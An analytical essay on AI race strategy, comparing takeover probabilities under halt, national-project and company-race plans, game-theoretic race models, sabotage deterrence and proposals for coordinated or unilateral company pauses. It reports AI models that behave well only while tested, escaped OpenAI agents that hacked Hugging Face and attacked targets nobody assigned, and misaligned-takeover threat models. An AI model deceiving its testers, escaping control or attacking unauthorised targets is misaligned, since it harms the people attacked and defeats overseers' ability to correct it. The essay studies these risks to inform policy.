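Campaigners could use these estimates to decide where to put their effort. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 percentage points, while shifting it to Plan C would add only 0.15. Working on Plan C would therefore be the better choice only if campaigners could raise its probability at least three times as easily as Plan A's. That is possible, because a few executives can decide to slow a company down, while Plan A needs two rival governments to reach an agreement and keep it for years.

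### How far the authors disagree

No civilisation has gone through such a transition before, so forecasters can't base these probabilities on how often each plan has worked. Lifland imagined each plan starting in early 2029, considered the different ways it might go, and gave the middle value of his estimates. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

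His co-authors know the plans as well as he does, because the AI Futures Project spent most of its time for a year on the scenario. They still disagree widely about what would happen if the leading company used up its lead. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%.

Lifland's own estimates vary too. His table gives a 60% chance of takeover under Plan C, which covers many ways of carrying out the plan, while he puts the chance at about 50% for the particular version told in the scenario. If a slight change in the question can move one forecaster's estimate by ten points, a five-point gap between two rows of the table means very little.

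The authors agree much more about Plan A than about Plan D. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover range from 70% to 81% under Plan A, but from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Greenblatt) under Plan D. This may be because a slow, supervised transition would leave time to correct mistakes, so its success depends less on how hard alignment turns out to be. But the authors also designed Plan A together and recommend it. Outsiders who doubt that inspectors could enforce it, or that regulators would do their jobs well, might disagree about Plan A as much as the authors disagree about the race.

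The value of slowing down depends heavily on whose estimates are used. Larsen and Kokotajlo think a company that uses up its lead by slowing down has about a 30% chance of avoiding takeover, and that Plan A would add at least 40 percentage points. Greenblatt gives the same company about an 80% chance, close to the highest figure anyone gives for Plan A. On his estimates, a careful company would provide most of the available benefit, which fits his earlier advice to focus on what companies can do. These figures come from different exercises with somewhat different definitions, but a disagreement this large would remain even after considerable adjustment.

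Greenblatt's figures from 2025 can't simply fill the gaps in Lifland's table. His Plan A and the one in *AI 2040*, which he co-wrote, both rely on international cooperation, but they are different policies. His earlier plan allowed ten years for safety work, while the later one has a transition of about six. He gave his own plan a 7% risk of takeover, whereas *AI 2040* gives its plan a risk of 19% to 30%.

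Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen, and all five rated Plan D the most likely. Larsen gives it a 50% chance, Lifland 25%, and the others about 30%. Their odds for Plan A range from 3% to 15%. The AI Futures Project says it is making a recommendation, not a prediction. It would be consistent for the authors to campaign for a plan they expect governments to reject, since its advantage over the likely outcome is so large.

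All the plans could start too late. In September 2026 Kokotajlo guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, a government that begins negotiating in early 2029 will already be dealing with an intelligence explosion. The table's estimates for Plan A would then be too high, because they are based on an agreement that comes in time to slow most of the transition.

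The *AI 2027* forecasters reviewed their predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the speed they had expected. By August 2026 they thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This gave the world somewhat more time than they had forecast, but the leading company's lead was also much smaller than forecast. The smaller lead matters more for a strategy of burning the lead, because extra years before the threshold don't help a company that reaches it at the same time as its rivals.

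### How hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives

Much of the disagreement is about how hard alignment is and how long it will be before AI can do almost any work a person can do at a computer. If alignment is fairly easy and such AI is still 20 years away, governments may need neither a halt nor a race. They could tighten ordinary regulation as problems appeared, while several developers worked on safe systems and on defences against misuse.

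If alignment is easy but powerful AI is less than five years away, racing becomes more attractive. The main danger would be that terrorists or dictators got powerful AI before anyone could defend against it, and there might be too little time to negotiate a treaty. A company with a short lead, or a national project with a longer one, could finish a safe system first and use it for defence. Even then, a halt might be better if society couldn't adapt to so much change in a few years, or if the race made war more likely.

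If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race. If the problem takes 30 years to solve, a careful company can't do much with six months, and its superintelligence would be as dangerous as anyone else's. Only a halt or very slow progress would provide enough time.

The hardest case to plan for is the one in between, where alignment is possible but some models learn to behave well only while people are testing them. A company might then release a dangerous system that had passed all its tests. Twenty years would probably be enough to understand the problem, but two might not be. With only two years, the choice between a halt and a race would depend on whether a few months of work with very capable AI could replace years of slower research.

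The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. If that is right, governments can't count on having 20 years for gradual regulation, and the difficulty of alignment matters most. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, who worked on the same scenario, still disagree about how difficult alignment is.

Uncertainty about alignment is a reason to prefer a strategy that governments can change later. They can make ordinary regulation stricter until it becomes a halt. A national race is much harder to reverse, because rivals who have spent years trying to beat each other have little reason to trust a sudden offer to stop. Governments can end a halt whenever they like, but factories may keep making better chips during it. Developers could then use all that new computing power at once, and progress might be faster than before the halt. A three-year halt would give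 researchers three years to work on safety, but they might have less time than they expected once it ended. Limits on chip production would reduce this problem.

MIRI's governance team compared the strategies without putting percentages on them. Besides the halt and the US National Project, it considered a world where companies compete under light regulation and one where countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The team prefers a halt, but it thinks the Off Switch would be useful even to people who doubt that alignment is a serious problem, because being able to monitor and restrict frontier AI would also help governments prevent terrorism and limit conflict between countries.

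## How rivals respond to a race or a halt

These estimates all depend on what rivals do in the meantime. Bessent said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, which could mean two things. China might want to keep going even if it knew the United States had stopped, in which case an agreement needs penalties large enough to deter cheating. Or China might be willing to stop but doubt that the United States would, in which case China mainly needs reassurance. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, these are two different games.

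### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who favour racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the version below before arguing against it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
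|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by stopping. A should therefore race whatever B does, and so should B, and they end up with 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will stop still gets more by racing.

Swapping the 3s and the 4s produces a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

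| Stag hunt | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by copying B. If both stop or both race, neither gains by switching alone. With these numbers, A should stop if it thinks the chance that B will stop is more than two-thirds.

The games differ only in whether a player would rather race or stop when the other stops. A player will want to race if it expects the winner to dominate the world safely, but will want to stop if it thinks the winner may well lose control of its own AI, because winning alone would then be dangerous too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

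*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But an executive risks little by endorsing a pause on a condition that he doesn't expect anyone to meet.

### A model of teams that cut corners

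Companies and governments can also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and much later work extends its model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

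A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others pick.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and *µ* is 2. Team A has a capability of 1.4 and team B has 1.0. The outcome depends on what they know:

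- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each should choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams. This comes to 1, or complete safety. A wins by 0.4 to 0, and there is no disaster.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it should choose *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its capability. A chooses 0.7, B chooses 0.5, and A wins by 0.7 to 0.5. The risk of disaster is 30%.
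- If both teams know both capabilities, B will drop all its precautions, because losing would be as bad for it as a disaster. B's score is then 1.0, so A can afford a safety level of only 0.4 if it wants to keep up. The risk of disaster is 60%.

In the last case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Knowing both capabilities is dangerous here because the rival is close. If B's capability were 0.2, A would know it could take every precaution and still win. If A knew only its own capability, it would still choose a safety level of 0.7 and run an unnecessary 30% risk.

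The next table averages over all the capabilities that the teams might have, using the formulas in the paper and keeping *µ* at 2.

| Risk of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

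Greater enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

In this model, it is always safest if companies know neither their own abilities nor their rivals'. Nobody can arrange that, because companies know a lot about their own abilities and anyone can compare released AI systems. The realistic choice is whether to let rivals know how far ahead the leader is.

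### When knowing the rival's progress makes a race safer

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and a quantity called decisiveness sets how much it matters. When decisiveness is zero, the race is a coin toss, and when it is very high, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety improves a country's chances more.

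Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capability. In one of the paper's simulations, with high enmity, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reached about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. When luck matters a great deal, rivals who know they are close have little reason to cut corners, and a country that learns it is far behind may give up. When luck hardly matters, rivals who know they are close sacrifice most of their safety.

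Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. But he kept the real numbers secret, and the Americans, who feared they were far behind, hurried to build more. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness would probably have calmed that race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, intensified competition by showing the Americans that a close rival was just ahead, and they rushed their own satellite programme. These examples fit the theory, but the paper doesn't test it on a full list of technology races.

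AI development has probably become more decisive since 2013. Developers then had little idea how to build general AI, whereas companies now improve a known kind of system and can predict roughly how much it will improve with more computing power. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the atomic bomb race changed in the same way. In 1939–40, scientists' estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. Once it was clear how to build a bomb, governments spent far more and published far less.

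When Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that losers can also cause disasters, the race becomes more dangerous, because each competitor's own precautions reduce less of the total risk it faces. Weak competitors may take more precautions, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but this doesn't offset the risks that stronger ones take. The original model therefore underestimates the danger of a race in which the winner can't stop the others.

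### When a moratorium serves a country's own interest

Both of these models limit how bad a disaster can be. When enmity is greatest, a disaster that kills everyone is only as bad as a rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit. In its model, two countries each choose whether to pause or race. Pausing is completely safe, but racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. In a catastrophe, each country suffers harm *C*, which can be any size.

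Racing adds 0.15 to a country's effective capability. How much this helps depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*q* − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

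In these formulas, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For two evenly matched countries, *q* is one half, and the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Assumptions | Each should race whatever the other does | Each should copy the other | Each should pause whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (*σ* = 0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
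| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Racing is less risky (5%) and helps less (0.05) | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | Above 5.2 |

The left-hand range is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle one is a stag hunt. On the first row's assumptions, a government should pause even while its rival races if it thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. This conclusion is very sensitive to the other assumptions, since doubling *σ* lowers that figure from nine to just over two.

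A lead can result in one country pausing while the other races. Under the first row's assumptions, suppose the leader's advantage is 0.2, slightly more than a country gains by racing. The leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the leader paused and the follower raced, the follower's chance of winning would rise from 12% to 38%. The leader should pause whatever the follower does once *C* exceeds about 1.4, but the follower should race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Above 3.6, a joint moratorium is the only stable outcome, so a lead makes agreement easier if the follower is frightened enough.

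Rivals' choices depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm, *C*, is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the spread of government AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about the size of *C*, because a government can set up an institute and still value victory more than safety. They accept that competition still dominates. The model also assumes that each country chooses only once and that both agree on how dangerous racing is. An American government that put the risk at 15% might face a Chinese one that put it at 1%, or the other way round.

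### Attack, sabotage and deterrence

A country that expects to lose an AI race might attack its rival instead of racing or pausing. Many supporters of an American race believe that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese leaders share these beliefs, they will expect to be defenseless against the United States once it builds superintelligence. They could prevent this only by acting beforehand, while their own forces still work. An American promise not to abuse the advantage would be hard to believe, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. The closer the United States came to winning, the stronger China's reason to attack would be. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would increase the risks of losing control of AI and of damaging liberal democracy.

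Attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, and Chinese leaders might prefer an uncertain future under American dominance to a war that could destroy their country. They might also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive, but an American who relies on that doubt to defend racing has to explain why winning is so urgent. The argument that racing could provoke an attack is therefore strongest against people who want to race because they expect the winner to take everything.

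Governments could also misjudge how close a rival is. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI's military value is harder to measure than a stock of planes and missiles, which inspectors can count. Each side might enter a crisis believing it would win, and one might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite it as an account of how such threats might sustain cooperation between the United States and China, since neither side gains by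 trying to break away if it expects sabotage.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. A bid for AI dominance might look like an ordinary training run, and a rival would have to decide within months, perhaps weeks, whether to attack. The threat would fail if the rival waited too long, but attacking too early could start a war over a commercial product. Sabotage also destroys machines but not knowledge, so the developer could resume elsewhere and try harder to hide.

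A threat of sabotage could also make both sides less cooperative. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for RAND, models a one-off game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give both countries the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers both countries share, such as misaligned AI. This is a serious objection to relying on sabotage alone, though sabotage might still work as the penalty in an agreement both countries wanted.

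Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could withstand a bad turn in AI development. They would neither race nor restrict progress. If their strategy worked, losing the race would matter less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this would lower *W*, which would also make a moratorium easier to agree on.

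### Whether losing would be worse than racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They grant their opponents' main assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate others, national security depends on who gets it, and other countries are racing or will. Racing could still lead to an AI takeover, misuse of AI by whoever controls it, a preventive war, a chain of social breakdowns or a gradual transfer of power to machines. These dangers have different causes, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the others.

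They then question whether being first would bring complete domination. If it wouldn't, the prize is smaller than racers think. They also argue that the United States can influence whether China races. Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet seem determined to build superintelligence, so an American race might create the rival it was meant to defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

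The best reply comes from Aschenbrenner, who calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in a passage quoted by *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He argues in *Situational Awareness* that governments won't take AI seriously enough to sign a treaty until they also understand what victory would be worth. By then, each will know that falling a few months behind could be permanent and will fear that the other is about to break out. Fear of AI may thus make both agreement and cheating more valuable.

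People who fear an authoritarian victory may also reject the usual ranking of outcomes. If permanent rule by a totalitarian superpower would be nearly as bad as extinction, then the extra harm from a catastrophe is small compared with the difference between winning and losing. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, *C* is close to zero, and two evenly matched countries should both race. This argument already accepts that extinction is terrible, so pointing that out does not refute it.

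But such a person need not oppose an agreement. In an even race, the United States would have about a 50% chance of losing, plus the added risk of catastrophe. If both countries stopped, its chance of losing would be no higher and catastrophe would be less likely. Even with *C* near zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer stopping together to racing together. The fear of losing to China is therefore a strong reason to refuse an agreement that China could cheat on, but a much weaker one if cheating were impossible. The United States would have less need of any agreement if it were confident of a large and lasting lead, but it would have to be right about that lead.

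### Few competitors

The models broadly support reducing the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that dividing the same resources among more firms increases total speed, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. In large enough markets, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

A few competitors can race very hard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that go from automating AI engineering to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the same progress takes 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Most of the improvement in safety comes from removing the competition for first place. The 18 months and the 75% come from an illustrative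 example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition to match that speed. The model therefore explains why companies might race so fast but doesn't predict that they will.

This counts in favour of a single project protected by a halt and against the leading-lab race, where companies would still compete even if only three remained. Gan also finds that if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This supports the case for total research transparency, but in practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can use whatever they publish.

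Safety audits do much less without a limit on speed. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, each company therefore still gains as much as before by going faster.

### A long lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team with a long enough lead can take every precaution and still win, provided both teams know the size of the lead. This supports using a lead for safety work, though the companies' present lead of zero to two months leaves little time for it. It also supports a single project, if its rivals know they can't catch up.

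Whether a larger lead makes a race safer depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines what countries do when they fall behind. A weak follower won't use a risky technology before it has caught up unless hostility is high. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results. A desperate country has little to lose by gambling. A single project that excluded China could therefore have a long lead and still provoke the risk-taking that the lead was meant to make unnecessary.

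Leads also last longer during a halt than their size suggests, because followers rely partly on copying the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a country six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it takes only 4.4 months. America's large advantage in chips may therefore matter more during a halt than its small lead in AI models.

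But that advantage shrinks if both countries keep building data centres while they obey the halt. After two years, in the same example, a country that broke the agreement could catch up in less than six months. The other country would have less time to respond, so it would need closer and more expensive monitoring. Gan calculates that both countries would find cooperation worthwhile for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 32 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

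The numbers are illustrative, but they raise a problem for long halts. The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, which would last in Gan's example only with cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or more shared safety research. A single project couldn't avoid the problem just by slowing down instead of halting. Gan finds that a slowdown can preserve the leader's advantage in capability while shortening the time a follower would later need to catch up.

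### Hidden progress

Armstrong and colleagues' warning about knowledge applies to competitors who each choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Real developers can speed up when a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever isn't stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even briefly. In between, both racing and staying within the safe limit are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else would find restraint easier.

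They then suppose that each firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay, so a firm can speed up in secret and build a lasting lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. This is a problem for the leading-lab race, in which companies keep their best models private. Companies that would slow down if their rivals did can't tell whether those rivals have.

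Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and firms aren't sure their rivals are rational. Slow detection can make endless racing stable, because news of a stop arrives too late for the other firm to follow. Somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop, which may prevent either from going first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes stable again.

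The models conflict less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is only slightly behind can make a leader careless, while learning that the rival has stopped can let the leader stop too. Companies in a race could keep their methods secret and still prove that they have slowed down. A single project could also show outsiders how fast it is going, so that they don't think it is about to win when it is being cautious.

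## Whether a leading company should stop first

A leading company controls its own training runs and could stop them tomorrow, without waiting for a treaty or for its competitors. How much good that would do depends on what the competitors do next, and partly on what the company has said it will do if they carry on.

People who argue about this often have different kinds of pause in mind. In the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, one speaker proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. Debates about company pauses have the same problem, because "pause" can mean at least four things.

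| Kind of pause | What the company does | If competitors carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, for good | Ends its frontier work whatever anyone else does | It stays out and loses its place |
| Alone, for a limited time | Stops until a set date, or until it has finished a particular job | It resumes as planned, with a smaller lead |
| On condition that others follow | Promises to stop once the others do, or stops first and resumes if nobody joins | It never stops, or it resumes |
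| Joint | Agrees on terms with the other leading companies, and all stop together | The agreement collapses |

A company that promises to stop once the others do gives up nothing in the meantime. But if every company makes that promise, they can all keep waiting for each other. A company that stops first accepts a small loss in the hope that the others will then stop too.

### Pausing together when a test fails

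In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a joint pause might operate. They wanted dangerous test results to trigger it, so that nobody would have to stop on a general suspicion. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people, finding software flaws or designing biological weapons.
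2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and keeps it from users. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to those already released, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers hear of the result, and they pause work on their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
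5. Work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

If competitors have to stop too when one company finds a danger, that company doesn't fall behind because it tested. Without such a rule, a company in a close race has a reason to test less or to interpret doubtful results generously. But a struggling company could use the rule to hold up its rivals with a false alarm, so someone independent would need to confirm the danger.

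The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with one auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. But their paper leaves open what counts as sufficiently dangerous, which models are similar enough to pause, and whether companies should stop doing the related research or only stop publishing it. The last question matters more now that AI does so much of the research.

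The idea had a rough trial in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, much as the scheme would have required. Its competitors should have paused similar models too. Dario Amodei later wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and that milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Still, no general pause followed.

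OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. This may be the most useful pause available to a company in second place, because it lengthens the leader's lead and makes it easier for the leader to slow down.

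But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. By September 2026 its own leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI, and Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. OpenAI kept competing. It could argue that Anthropic isn't careful enough or that OpenAI is actually ahead, and the race is close enough that it might sincerely believe either.

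### The argument over stopping alone

Scott Alexander warns that a careful company that stops alone will leave the frontier to people who care less about the risks. He is probably right that most competitors would carry on, at least at first. It is harder to say how much worse the outcome would be. Roger Dearnaley offers illustrative odds in a comment on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's training delay. If things have an 80% chance of going well when the careful company goes first, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet.

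That assumes no competitor stops too. If a pause by everyone would raise the chance to 90%, the careful company should stop for good when it thinks its competitors are more than two-thirds likely to join it. If its care adds only five points instead of twenty, raising the chance from 60% to 65%, it should stop when they are more than one-sixth likely to join. People who think a few months of careful work can't solve alignment should be much more willing to see a good company stop, because they don't think the world would lose much if it did.

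Irving objects that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped either its frontier training runs or all of its capability research, including small experiments. It moves its staff to alignment and product work, so it keeps its people and its income. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

Being able to resume greatly improves the odds. Suppose a failed pause reduces the company's lead and lowers the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 78%. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that competitors will follow is more than one-sixth. These numbers are invented, but the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-sixth because the company can resume, which Alexander's argument against stopping for good doesn't address.

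Irving would let the company define the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, then tighten the definition later with others. This is far easier than agreeing on one definition for the whole industry. But it makes the pause less persuasive, because competitors can't easily tell whether a company that drew its own boundaries has given up anything important. Product work, for example, can also make models more capable. This matters because the company would be pausing partly to set an example.

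Irving's complaint about promises to pause if others do is that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. This applies partly to his own plan, since the company that stops first must decide whether anyone has really followed. The company could set a deadline by announcing that it will resume after three months unless named competitors have stopped and let outsiders confirm it. It would then have less to interpret, and its staff would know what they were waiting for.

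In the reply to critics that Pace quotes, Alexander says he wouldn't ask Democratic candidates to drop out halfway through an election that Republicans would then win, or ask honest people to leave Twitter to the dishonest. Both comparisons fit leaving the frontier permanently, but they fit a temporary pause badly, because a candidate who drops out can't rejoin the race later. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin complains that every company could use the same excuse to accelerate. That is a reason to distrust racing, but it doesn't show that stopping alone would work.

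### Burned time and public departures

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander underestimates the harm a leading company does by continuing. Every advance uses up time that everyone needs, even if the company is careful. A leader's new model shows others what is possible, gives them something to copy and brings money into the field.

However, one company could delay progress only for a limited time by stopping alone. If Anthropic stopped, another American company would soon reach the same point, though perhaps a little later than otherwise because it would have less to copy. If all the leading American companies stopped, the nearest developers would be Chinese and further behind. A joint pause could therefore last several times as long before others caught up, and a lone pause is valuable mainly because it might lead to a joint one.

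Mowshowitz also thinks it obviously works when people quit the leading companies and raise the alarm as they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did this in September 2026. Axios reports that he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. Amodei called for slower progress soon afterwards but gave other reasons, so it is hard to credit Coxon with more than drawing attention to the problem.

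Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example for Mowshowitz's side. He left OpenAI in 2024, and the company probably wouldn't let an employee publish his scenarios or testify to the Senate so freely.

Resignations can also do harm, because a good alignment researcher may be hard to replace. Mowshowitz thinks a few more resignations could help even if the race continues. That seems right for capabilities researchers, who can leave without making models less safe. For alignment researchers, it depends on whether the company was using their work to decide when to stop.

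### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it since 2023 to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to do this unilaterally. About 140 people then planned a march in San Francisco to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for a weaker promise, that they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major lab credibly did the same. Amodei and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea at Davos without committing their companies to it.

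OpenAI's partial pause followed a real incident, but the company still released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, within weeks. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such warnings by pointing out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

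Employees at several companies wanted more, but their "Pacing the Frontier" petition doesn't demand that their own employers stop first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, treats safe development as dependent on restraint, safety research and the ability to evaluate risks.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had worked together against targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

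Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Others give much the same reason for a leading company to wait until late in the race before using its lead for safety work, but Amodei believes the useful period has already started.

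Amodei's plan has three steps. In September, Anthropic committed to only one of them on its own: letting embedded outside evaluators check whether it keeps its promises. It would slow down if others did, since limits on the rate of progress would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and later with authoritarian governments. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training.

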